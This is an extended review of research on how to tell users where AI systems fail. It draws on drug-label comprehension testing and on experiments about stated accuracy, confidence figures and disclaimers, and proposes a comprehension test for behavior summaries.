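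People also carry their expectations from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed by task. For every 10 points higher someone estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

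It is reasonable for users to carry over some of their judgment of a model from one task to another, since the quality of its grammar is weak evidence about its other work. But a user who learns slowly, and partly from the wrong task, could avoid many mistakes by reading about where the system fails.

### Telling people where the AI fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested behavior descriptions, which they define as explanations of how an AI performs on a particular group of cases. One of their examples is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Developers often know of such weaknesses but can't easily remove them, because retraining a model to fix one failure can cause others.

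The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of three jobs. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, some sorted satellite images into ten types of landscape, and some identified ten species of bird. For each job, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answer for every item, and 25 saw the AI's answers with behavior descriptions. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that the AI was 90% accurate.

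Everyone labeled 30 items. The "AI" was a script, which let the researchers fix the number of errors:

| Items | AI's accuracy | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 main items | 95% | All kinds | All kinds | All kinds |
| 5 items, first weak group | 40% | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| 5 items, second weak group | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

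The script's real accuracy was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%. The descriptions appeared only next to the ten items in the weak groups and said, for example, that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item or confused two classes 80% of the time.

On the hotel reviews, people with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, who got about 56% right. The advantage was probably between 6 and 22 percentage points, but they would have done better by copying all of the AI's answers. On the birds, people with descriptions also did significantly better than people working alone, and they beat the AI's 73% accuracy. On the satellite images, the three groups did about equally well. People working alone already got around 90% right, so an AI with 73% accuracy could do little to help them.

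The descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy compared with the AI alone in any of the three tasks, though with about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The descriptions had their clearest effect with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on them than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the description did about as well as people with no AI. As the researchers had expected, warning people about a group the AI handles poorly helped them correct its mistakes.

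Cabrera and colleagues hadn't expected the other mechanism, which was that people with descriptions seemed to follow the AI more on the 20 main items, where it was nearly always right. They suggest that when errors are confined to well-defined groups, the rest of a system's output seems more dependable. They call this the more consistent of the two effects, but in the tests they report for the main items, people with descriptions had a clear advantage only over people with no AI. The idea is promising but needs a larger experiment.

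The descriptions didn't help people with either group of hotel reviews on which the AI did poorly, because participants who learned that the AI was probably wrong still couldn't tell a genuine review from a fake one themselves. Since there were only two possible answers, they could have reversed the AI's answer every time, but apparently few people realized this. Someone who did that for the ten reviews in these groups and followed the AI on the rest would have gotten 26 out of 30 right. A description such as "For reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the opposite of the AI's answer is usually right" might have worked better than "20% accurate".

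People who had descriptions of the reviews or the birds became more accurate over the 30 items. The descriptions did not significantly affect how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. Asking users for their opinion would therefore have missed the effect on the woodpecker items.

The experiment was easier than real life in one important way, because each description appeared beside the item it applied to. Participants didn't have to remember it or recognize when it was relevant. Users who read a summary once, before they start, have to do both. The dog app could come closer to the experiment by showing the 24% failure rate when it detects that part of the dog is hidden. The participants also had nothing at stake and weren't experts, and all three tasks were classification, which is simpler than what people ask of a chatbot.

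### Which failures deserve a place

Cabrera and colleagues followed three rules in writing their descriptions. A description should be actionable, helping the user decide whether to override the AI and what to do instead. It should be simple, because earlier research found that people who saw more detail about a model were worse at spotting its errors. And it should cover only significant failures, those that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore messages that appear constantly. The researchers took these rules from earlier studies and didn't test them against alternatives.

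"The app is less accurate in difficult conditions" fails the first rule. "If part of the dog is hidden, take another photograph, because the app gets 24 in 100 such photographs wrong" follows all three, as long as the second photograph shows the whole dog.

A summary should list severe failures on their own line, however rare they are, because a combined rate hides them. Suppose a health chatbot misspells the name of a drug in 30 of every 1,000 answers and gives a dangerous dose in 1. Its combined failure rate is 3.1%, and nearly all of those failures are harmless. An update that halved the misspellings but doubled the dangerous doses would lower the rate to 1.7%.

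How reliable a system has to be also depends on the user. If relying on a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, relying on the system makes sense only when its chance of being right is at least k/(1 + k). For a pub quiz, k might be 1 and the threshold 50%. For a drug dose, k could be 99 or more, and the threshold at least 99%. A writer can't know k for every reader, so a label such as "reliable enough" would be wrong for some. The failure rate and a plain statement of what can go wrong let readers judge for themselves.

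A summary should also show how well people do without the system, like the placebo column in a drug facts box. Artificial Analysis reports that on the GPQA science questions, experts with doctorates get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34% even with web access. Fable 5's score of 55.56%, with refusals counted as failures, is below an expert's and well above what most users could achieve by searching. Few tests offer such a comparison. For instance, OpenAI's chart of false claims compares four of its own models, but doesn't include a person using a search engine.

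Any of these figures can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated July 9. The separate *GPT-5.6 August Updates* followed the next month, and the card for GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. On September 22, OpenAI corrected that card's results on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. The company also advises against comparing most scores in older cards with newer ones, because its tests and grading change. A model's score can also fall when the model hasn't changed. Most models lost points on AA-Omniscience in October 2026 because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

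An old summary can do harm even when an update makes the system better overall. Suppose an update to the dog app cuts its errors on the 100 photographs of partly hidden dogs from 24 to 6, but raises its errors on the 900 photographs of whole dogs from 36 to 45. The overall failure rate drops from 6% to 5.1%. A user who follows the old summary still checks only the photographs of partly hidden dogs, which left 36 errors uncaught before the update and leaves 45 after it.

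The summary should name the version it describes and the test date. When an update changes where the system fails, the company should tell existing users about the change, because they formed their habits using the old version. Cabrera and colleagues suggest rerunning the same tests on each new model and showing people the revised descriptions when the model is released.

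## How do non-experts read AI labels, and how should understanding be tested?

A summary can list the relevant failures for the correct version of an AI system and still be useless to someone who misreads it. Drug regulators face the same problem, because a person who buys a painkiller in a supermarket may have only the label for guidance. The United States and the European Union have established methods for testing whether the public understands a drug label or leaflet, and studies of AI labels can be judged against those methods.

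### How the United States tests a drug label

US regulations require nonprescription drug labels to be "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual", including people with low comprehension. According to a December 2025 notice in the Federal Register, manufacturers who want to sell a new drug without a prescription often have to conduct consumer studies first. One kind is the label comprehension study, which the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains step by step.

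The manufacturer first lists its communication objectives, the messages people must understand to use the drug safely. Before the study, it decides what share of people should understand each of the most important messages. The guidance sets no general pass mark, because the target should depend on how much harm a misunderstanding could do.

Almost anyone who might use the drug can take part. The sample should include about the same proportion of people with low literacy as the adult population. Investigators have to identify them with a reading test because education level is not a reliable substitute.

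Participants may look at the label while they answer. In many questions, they apply it to an invented person. The guidance's examples include how many teaspoons of "Drug X" Jennifer should give her son, who is 8 years old and weighs 52 pounds, and whether John, who has diabetes, can take the drug. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, so the interviewer follows up with "Why did you say that?" The guidance also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer may pick it as the responsible choice.

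A message passes only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its score is above the target. The interval is the range of scores for the whole public that fit the sample's results. If the target is 80%, a score of 82% from a small sample is not enough, because the interval would extend below 80%.

In 2018 the FDA had such a study done on its own label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Manufacturers had complained that having to run consumer studies was a barrier to selling naloxone without a prescription, so the agency wrote a model label and paid contractors to test it. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* covers interviews with 710 people, a third of whom had low literacy. Participants first described what they would do for a friend who had overdosed, then answered questions about invented cases. The table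 shows the share of people who answered correctly or acceptably, with the lower confidence limit in brackets.

| Message | Lower limit required | All participants | Low-literacy participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0%) | 91.6% (87.3%) |
| Give a dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9%) | 94.9% (91.3%) |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9%) | 81.4% (75.9%) |
| All three of these steps | 85% | 81.1% (78.0%) | 67.5% (61.2%) |
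| Repeat the dose every 2–3 minutes if needed | 85% | 93.8% (91.8%) | 86.9% (81.9%) |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% (88.8%) | 83.1% (77.7%) |
| The drug treats opioid overdoses | 80% | 96.5% (94.9%) | 93.2% (89.3%) |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% (92.6%) | 87.3% (82.4%) |

Six of the eight messages passed. The instruction to call 911 narrowly missed its target. Of the 69 people who got it wrong, 44 would have called, but only after waiting or depending on whether the person woke up. Scores for the three steps together were much lower than for any single step. Similarly, *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) found in earlier research that readers have difficulty with these labels when they must combine several pieces of information. Readers of a behavior summary that gives different failure rates for different situations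 must do the same.

The overall results also hide a large gap between readers. If the targets had applied to the low-literacy group separately, only four of the eight messages would have passed, though partly because smaller groups have wider confidence intervals.

Results also depend on how answers are scored. When asked what the drug is for, 96.5% of participants gave a correct or acceptable answer, but only 60.1% gave a strictly correct one. Testers have to define "acceptable" in advance, or almost any label could pass.

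A label that misses a target can still be accepted, and the FDA accepted this one for use without a prescription. Its reviewers noted that 17 of the 69 people had mentioned calling 911 when answering a later question, and they recommended that manufacturers look for clearer wording.

### How the European Union tests a leaflet

EU law requires manufacturers to consult patients on the leaflet in each medicine package, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The European Commission's guideline, available in the Kosovo Medicines Agency's *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), describes one in an annex. An interviewer asks one person at a time 12 to 15 questions, taking no more than 45 minutes. The participant has to find the relevant passage and explain it in their own words. The questions use different words from the leaflet so that people can't answer by matching phrases.

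To pass, 90% of participants must find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. That is 81% overall, which the guideline treats as 16 out of 20 people. Each question must reach 16 on its own. The manufacturer may revise the leaflet between rounds but must recruit new people each time. The guideline suggests including people who don't use written documents at work or who find written information difficult.

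Twenty people are too few to establish how well the public understands a leaflet. If 16 of them answer a question correctly, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is only about 56%. A question that only 65% of the public could answer would still pass, with at least 16 correct answers, about 12% of the time. A test this small is better suited to finding faults in the leaflet, and it is cheap enough to repeat after each revision.

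*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of official rules on drug information. In one study, two groups of 20 people tested the European Commission's model leaflet against an alternative by information designers. At least 16 readers answered correctly on 3 of the 15 questions with the official leaflet, and on 8 with the alternative. In another study, readers of three leaflets that complied with EU rules found only 75% of the information they were looking for, but understood about 90% of what they found.

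Testing whether people can find a fact, separately from whether they understand it, would be especially useful for AI. A lay user might be able to understand much of the page on false statements in the GPT-6 Astra system card but never find it.

### Liking a label and understanding it

Asking people whether a label is clear is a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it, as drug research shows. In a national US survey described by Yang and colleagues, 87% of 3,852 adults who had received a Medication Guide, the leaflet for drugs with serious risks, rated understanding it as anything from "about average" to "very easy". When other researchers tested 449 patients on such guides, the average score was 52.7%, and people with low literacy scored 23.7 points lower than the rest. The two studies involved different people, and the 87% includes those who answered only "about average",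 but the gap between ratings and scores is too large to ignore.

Popular design features can also fail to help. In a study of 80 people, adding a section of headline points to a leaflet didn't help participants find or understand information, although they liked it.

### What patients made of an AI label

The most detailed experiment on AI labels for patients relied on such ratings. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, recruited 340 US patients from a registry of research volunteers. They saw labels for a fictional smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots. The labels varied in eight kinds of information, including the app's accuracy, who had approved it and what happens to the user's data.

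In the first part, each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. Each figure is the average number of percentage points that a piece of information added to the chance that a patient picked the device.

| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval (mentioned or not) | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Performance (high or low) | 16.6 | 14.9 |
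| A doctor or other provider checks the results (mentioned or not) | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value over usual care (mentioned or not) | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing (opt-in or opt-out) | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Expert endorsement (mentioned or not) | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Validation (external or internal) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety checks (proactive or reactive) | 0.1, not significant | 0.7, not significant |

In the second part, each patient rated four labels one at a time. In 84.2% of the ratings, patients agreed that the label was easy to understand, and none of the eight kinds of information significantly changed this. Zhu and colleagues conclude that patients' preferences "were not due to a lack of understanding", but they did not ask the patients what the labels meant. Later in the article, they suggest that patients may have given little weight to privacy, validation and safety checks because these were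 too abstract or poorly understood. That explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the ratings as evidence that patients understood the labels.

External validation, for example, tests a device on people outside the group it was developed with, which helps show whether the accuracy figures will hold for a new user. Patients who understood this should arguably have cared about it more than the 2.8 points indicate.

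The accuracy figures on the label are also easy to misread. One is the app's accuracy for patients who have atrial fibrillation, and the other is its accuracy for patients who don't. As with the essay detector, neither figure is the probability that an alert on someone's watch is correct. A patient could find both figures clear and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

There is some indirect evidence that patients with low health literacy (skill in reading medical information) struggled more. High performance raised their trust by only 11.1 points, compared with 22.0 among patients with high health literacy. It raised willingness to use the device by 7.7 and 21.4 points, respectively. The less literate patients may instead have understood the numbers but cared less about them, and a scored comprehension question would have distinguished the two explanations. The sample also makes any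 claim of good comprehension optimistic, since 78% of the patients had at least a bachelor's degree and only 1.2% had no education beyond high school.

### Model cards and certification marks

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a card that describes an AI system's purpose, benefits and risks, and the measures taken against those risks. They asked 235 people to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, using either the card or a full impact assessment report. The participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

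This is closer to the drug tests than a rating is, because participants had to use the information. It can still miss specific errors. Someone can argue well against a system while misreading how often it fails, and the average email quality doesn't show which messages on the card participants understood.

Bogucka and colleagues also describe a study by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed non-experts short and long versions of a model card. Participants found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A company that judged its card by how much readers trusted the AI might therefore choose a version that they find harder to understand.

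An interactive card lets readers try the model as well as read about it. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied this idea using a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. They first interviewed ten experts about a design that let users enter their own sentences and see how the model performed on different subgroups of the data. All ten doubted that a non-expert analyst would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it, and three said that even students struggle with terms such as "precision" and "recall". The researchers then built a working version and interviewed 20 analysts who use such models at work but have no formal training in them. They concluded that well-designed interaction helps these users.

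These interviews are a good source of design ideas, but they don't show how many readers would interpret a card correctly. The analysts also knew more about AI than most people do. Letting lay users interact with a model is also risky, because they can draw the wrong conclusions from a few answers, as Vafa and colleagues found.

In another set of interviews, for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people who saw prototype AI labels found their simplicity helpful but also wanted more detail. They disagreed about whom the labels were for. A writer who doesn't know the intended reader can't choose which messages to test.

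Certification marks require little reading, since they only have to convey that someone has checked the product. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment services, describes the evidence on such labels as mixed. A 2024 study found that AI certification labels had no effect. A 2008 study also found that labels had no effect on trust, possibly because participants didn't know what the label meant. Yet in a survey, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors said certifications are very important when they look for a financial advisor, which suggests that what people say they value in a label is a poor guide to how it affects them.

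People's understanding of AI material can be measured with a scored test. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) measured how accurately 316 people understood two kinds of explanation of an AI system's output. About 71% of them reported having at most some knowledge of AI. The same approach would work for a label or a behavior summary.

### Trust in a product that doesn't deserve it

Zhu and colleagues treat higher trust mostly as a good result, but warn that overstated benefits could create "misplaced confidence". Whether higher trust is good depends on the product. In their experiment, a line about regulatory approval raised trust about as much as reporting high instead of low performance did. A company with an inaccurate app could therefore add one true sentence about approval and regain roughly all the trust it lost by reporting the app's accuracy. Patients who saw the approval line were also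 less inclined to seek a second opinion, which would catch the app's errors.

Approval is evidence of quality, so it is reasonable to trust an approved device more. But people can read too much into approval, as many did with FDA approval in Schwartz and Woloshin's trial. A comprehension test could detect this by asking people what approval means.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* mentions a 2020 finding that labels raised trust in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness but had no further effect above that level. If this holds for AI products in general, labels mostly increase trust in the products users should trust least.

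A study can detect unearned trust by testing the same label design on a good product and a bad one. Suppose that 60% of people would use either of two dog apps before seeing a label. One app gets 4 in 100 photographs wrong, and the other gets 24 in 100 wrong. A quality mark raises willingness to use each app to 80%. A label with failure rates raises it to 80% for the first app and lowers it to 30% for the second. Average willingness is higher with the quality mark (80% versus 55%), but only the failure rates help people choose the better app. By this measure, the accuracy figures in Zhu and colleagues' experiment informed patients to some extent, since people preferred the more accurate device.

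### A test for a behavior summary

A test for AI could combine the American and European methods. The dog app's summary, for instance, gives 96 right and 4 wrong answers out of 100 for whole dogs, and 76 and 24 for partly hidden ones. Participants would keep it in view and answer questions such as these:

1. Maria has photographed two dogs in the park. One is fully visible, and a bench hides half of the other. She has time to look up only one of the app's answers. Which one should she look up, and why?
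2. Sam runs an animal shelter and puts 200 photographs through the app. Each one shows the whole dog. About how many will the app get wrong?
3. Ben has heard that the app can now identify cats as well. According to the summary, how often will it get his cat's breed right? What makes you think so?

In the first question, the correct answer is that Maria should look up the half-hidden dog, because the app makes more mistakes on photographs like that. She has time to look up only one dog, so participants have to use the difference between the two error rates. Asking whether she should check an answer would be less informative, because "yes" always sounds responsible, as "talk to a doctor" does in a drug study.

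The answer to the second question is 8. Someone who says 4 has copied the number without noticing that the total has doubled, and someone who says 48 has used the rate for hidden dogs. The third question has no numerical answer, because the summary doesn't cover cats. Participants who say "96 out of 100" have extended the figure to a task nobody tested. The follow-up separates those who noticed that cats are missing from those who answer "I don't know" because they are confused.

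People could answer the first question correctly from common sense, since a half-hidden dog is harder to identify. Prior knowledge seems to have helped in the naloxone study too, where 92.5% of people who already knew of the drug understood that they should call 911 immediately, compared with 87.7% of the others. FDA label studies have no control group, but a test of an AI summary should have one. If 70% of people who see only "This app can make mistakes" choose the half-hidden dog, and 90% of people who read the summary do, the gain is 20 points.

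A third group could read a version of the summary with much higher failure rates. These readers should be less willing to use the app than people who read the original. The app has to be fictional, because giving people false figures about a real product would deceive them. Zhu and colleagues chose a hypothetical device partly for this reason.

The company would set a target for each question in advance, perhaps 80% for the dog app and 90% for a health chatbot's warning about drug doses. With 200 readers and a target of 80%, at least 172 (86%) would have to answer correctly for the lower confidence limit to exceed the target. The company should publish the results for people with low literacy separately and, as in the EU, should not average scores across questions. Rounds of ten or twenty interviews before the test would expose most of the bad wording at little cost.

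Passing a comprehension test would show that people can apply the summary when an interviewer shows it to them. The FDA cautions in its guidance that comprehension studies don't predict behavior. Yang and colleagues reviewed a study of 1,397 adults in which two one-page drug leaflets were easier to understand than a four-page guide, but the leaflets' readers made no better decisions in an applied task. Separate experiments are therefore needed to test how a summary affects people's reliance on an AI system.

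Companies will object to the cost and delay. The drug industry already does, and the US Chamber of Commerce complains that the requirements for consumer studies are not always clear or consistently applied, according to RAPS, a news service for regulatory professionals. The naloxone study suggests one solution, which is for a public body to test a common template once and for each company to test only what is specific to its product.

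AI models also change far more often than drugs do. The EU guideline lets manufacturers rely on earlier tests of similar leaflets but requires a new test when a medicine has a new active ingredient or a critical safety issue. By the same principle, a company could change "4 in 100" to "5 in 100" without a new test but would need one before adding a new kind of failure. For translations, the guideline normally accepts a test in one language, but Yang and colleagues want a separate test in each because the effect of wording differed between the two languages in a bilingual experiment.

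## Do statements about accuracy and limits lead people to rely on AI more appropriately?

A reader can pass a comprehension test on a summary and still accept the same wrong answers as before. To find out whether a disclosure changes behavior, researchers measure over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance, the share of right answers that they reject. A disclosure that reduces over-reliance usually increases under-reliance, so an experiment has to measure both.

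### General and targeted distrust

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Fifteen of the questions are of one difficult kind, and it gets only 6 of those right. It makes one mistake on the other 85. A user working alone would get 60% of either kind right. For each question, the user can follow the AI or override it with their own judgment.

| What the user does | Right answers in the end | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
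|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Overrides 15 answers at random | 85.5 | 85% | 15% |
| Overrides the 15 answers of the difficult kind | 93 | 10% | 7% |

In the second row, the user follows 85 answers, of which 76.5 are right on average, and gets 9 of the other 15 right alone. In the third row, the user also overrides 15 answers and gets 9 of them right, but 84 of the 85 answers the user follows are right. Compared with following every answer, general distrust lowers the number of right answers by 4.5, while targeted distrust raises it by 3.

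The second row also shows a problem with these two measures. A user who follows 85% of wrong answers seems to trust the AI far too much, yet would do better by following it more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they rely on it too little. Yet most of their errors come from accepting the AI's mistakes, which counts as over-reliance. The usual definitions also treat all accepted mistakes alike, whether the person's own answer was much more likely to be right than the AI's or about equally likely.

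Their alternative compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. It splits the person's loss into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

R is the ideal decision-maker's score, and B is the person's actual score. Rᵐ is the best score anyone could reach while following the AI as often as this person does. Δ is the most that combining the human and the AI could improve on the score of the better one alone.

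In the example, R is 93 and Δ is 3. The user who follows everything has a reliance loss of (93 − 90) / 3 = 1 and no discrimination loss. The user who overrides at random overrides the right number of answers but picks the wrong ones, so the reliance loss is 0 and the discrimination loss is (93 − 85.5) / 3 = 2.5. (Guo and colleagues count only cases in which the person and the AI disagree, a refinement that the example leaves out.)

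Guo and colleagues suggest that an accuracy figure could help people who misjudge how often the AI is right. The figure does not help them tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which requires information about particular kinds of cases or about the individual answer.

### What an accuracy figure does

The main experiments on stated accuracy are older than today's chatbots. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people in the United States to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, people saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others had read that it was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests. These figures were true because the researchers had built a model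 with each accuracy, and all four models gave the same predictions for the 40 cases in the experiment.

People who read that the model had been 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests switched to its prediction more often than those who read 60%, 70% or nothing. After 20 cases, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The figure from the earlier tests still affected how often people switched in the remaining 20 cases, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation, down from 6.1%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no clear difference.

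The researchers then varied the score that people saw halfway through. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy (60% or 90%) no longer mattered once people saw the model get only 55% right, but it still mattered if they saw the model get everything right. In a third, with 1,042 people, both the stated accuracy (50% or 90%) and the observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model afterwards. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that both kinds of accuracy influence people more than the model's confidence in a particular prediction does.

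A stated accuracy figure therefore loses some, but not always all, of its influence as people see how a system performs. Its influence may last longer with a chatbot, because users don't see a score after 20 questions. Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, so their results don't show whether people followed it at the right times.

Stating an AI's accuracy can also change how much people rely on it in the wrong direction, although it helped in one study. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, the same task that Cabrera and colleagues later used for behavior descriptions. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Those working alone got 51.1% right, no better than guessing. Those who saw the AI's answers got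 61.9% right, and those who were also correctly told that the AI was about 87% accurate got 74.6% right. The accuracy figure reduced under-reliance, but people would have done better by copying every answer.

The researchers then gave other participants false figures of 70%, 60% and 50%. People who read "50%" followed the AI significantly more than people who read no figure, even though 50% accuracy is no better than chance in a choice between two options. This extra reliance disappeared when participants also read that the AI "is correct 5 out of 10 times".

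One possible reason is that any technical detail makes a system look more credible. In the same study, people also followed the AI more when the screen highlighted random words in the review as if they explained the AI's answer. If so, a company that publishes a poor accuracy figure as a warning could reassure its users instead. The evidence for this effect is mixed. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an accuracy figure of 60% followed the model about as often as people who saw no figure. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a follow-up to Lai and Tan's study, found no significant increase in reliance from an accuracy statement combined with guidelines. Adding a count to the percentage is still an easy precaution, even though it didn't help readers of drug tables.

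Explaining the accuracy figure more clearly may not be enough either. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made a system's accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

### Confidence in a single answer

Some AI systems can attach a confidence figure to each answer. These figures are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, about 72% of the answers given with 72% confidence should be right. Models' raw figures are often too high.

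*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared ways of showing an AI's confidence to 50 people who judged 15 photographs of skin lesions. Participants first decided alone whether each lesion was cancer, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. One group saw no confidence figure, one saw the raw figure (such as 82) and one saw the calibrated figure (72). A fourth group saw the calibrated figure as a count: out of 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

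Participants were right 53% of the time on their own, and their final decisions were right 67% of the time. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images (80%). When people disagreed with the AI, only those who saw the counts switched more often when its confidence was higher. Among those who saw either percentage, the AI's confidence had no detectable effect on switching.

However, the counts did not reduce how often people followed the AI's mistakes. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 8 of 18 cases with no figure (44%), 12 of 24 with the raw figure (50%), 14 of 23 with the calibrated figure (61%) and 12 of 21 with the counts (57%). These differences could easily be due to chance, and the groups of about a dozen people were too small to detect a moderate improvement. Most participants were also young and well educated.

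People also can't use a confidence figure to spot errors that the AI makes confidently. In one case, 86% of participants recognized a cancer that the AI called benign with 94% raw confidence. Testers who look at many such errors may find a visible feature that the errors share, which a summary could then describe.

When 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine, expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but" made them agree with it less often and answer more accurately, although some over-reliance remained. *What large language models know and what people think they know* describes experiments in which researchers adjusted the wording of a model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence. This helped people judge how likely its answers were to be right and tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident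 in the answers even when they were no more accurate.

These results suggest that phrases that vary with the answer work better than a fixed notice. How well they work depends on how accurately the model can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. If a company adds "I'm not sure" to every answer, the phrase is just another fixed notice.

### A disclaimer below every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a persistent disclaimer in a trial with 400 US adults. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose advice that was wrong about half the time.

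One group saw the advice alone. A second saw it with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. A third saw it with the words the model had been unsure of marked in red and pink. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out what it implied.

To compare the groups, the researchers divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often, so they can't tell good advice from bad. In the worked example, the user who follows everything and the user who overrides at random both have a ratio of 1, while the user who overrides only the difficult kind has a ratio of about 9.

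The disclaimer raised this ratio significantly on the logic questions, where people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. Neither of the other two changes raised it significantly on either task. With the jars, the disclaimer made people rely less on the advice in general, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Marking uncertain words had the least effect of the three changes and gave people a worse opinion of the advice. The marks showed how unsure the model was of its next word, which can differ from how likely a statement is to be false. Withholding the final answer made people better at resisting bad advice, but they took considerably longer.

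None of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers on either task. On the logic questions, participants got 36.0% right at first and 46.1% right after the AI's advice. If they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it, they would have got 62.1% right.

This result is better than one might expect from a disclaimer that is the same for every answer, but it is one positive result among several comparisons. Each person saw the disclaimer at most four times, so the trial can't show whether people would still read it after a month. The AI also gave wrong advice half the time, far more often than a current model would on most questions. The more often an AI is right, the more good answers people reject by being cautious about all of them.

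### People need a way to check

The disclaimer may have helped with the logic questions because people could act on it by rereading the argument and looking for a flaw. Rereading advice about how many jellybeans are in a jar doesn't show whether the advice is right. The behavior descriptions similarly helped people identify woodpeckers, which they could do on their own, but didn't help them spot fake hotel reviews.

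In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (April 2026) also found that the best form of support depends on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people tried to infer the missing panel in visual puzzles. They were told on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident, but their score stayed about the same, at 48.8%. Even though they had been told the AI's accuracy, they clearly didn't follow it whenever they were unsure.

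In the second experiment, 100 people solved similar puzzles with different kinds of support from an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for people who read an explanation written by a language model. That difference was not quite statistically significant across the groups, and overall accuracy was similar with every kind of support.

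The third experiment used ten LSAT questions and 80 people, with the AI again right on 60%:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

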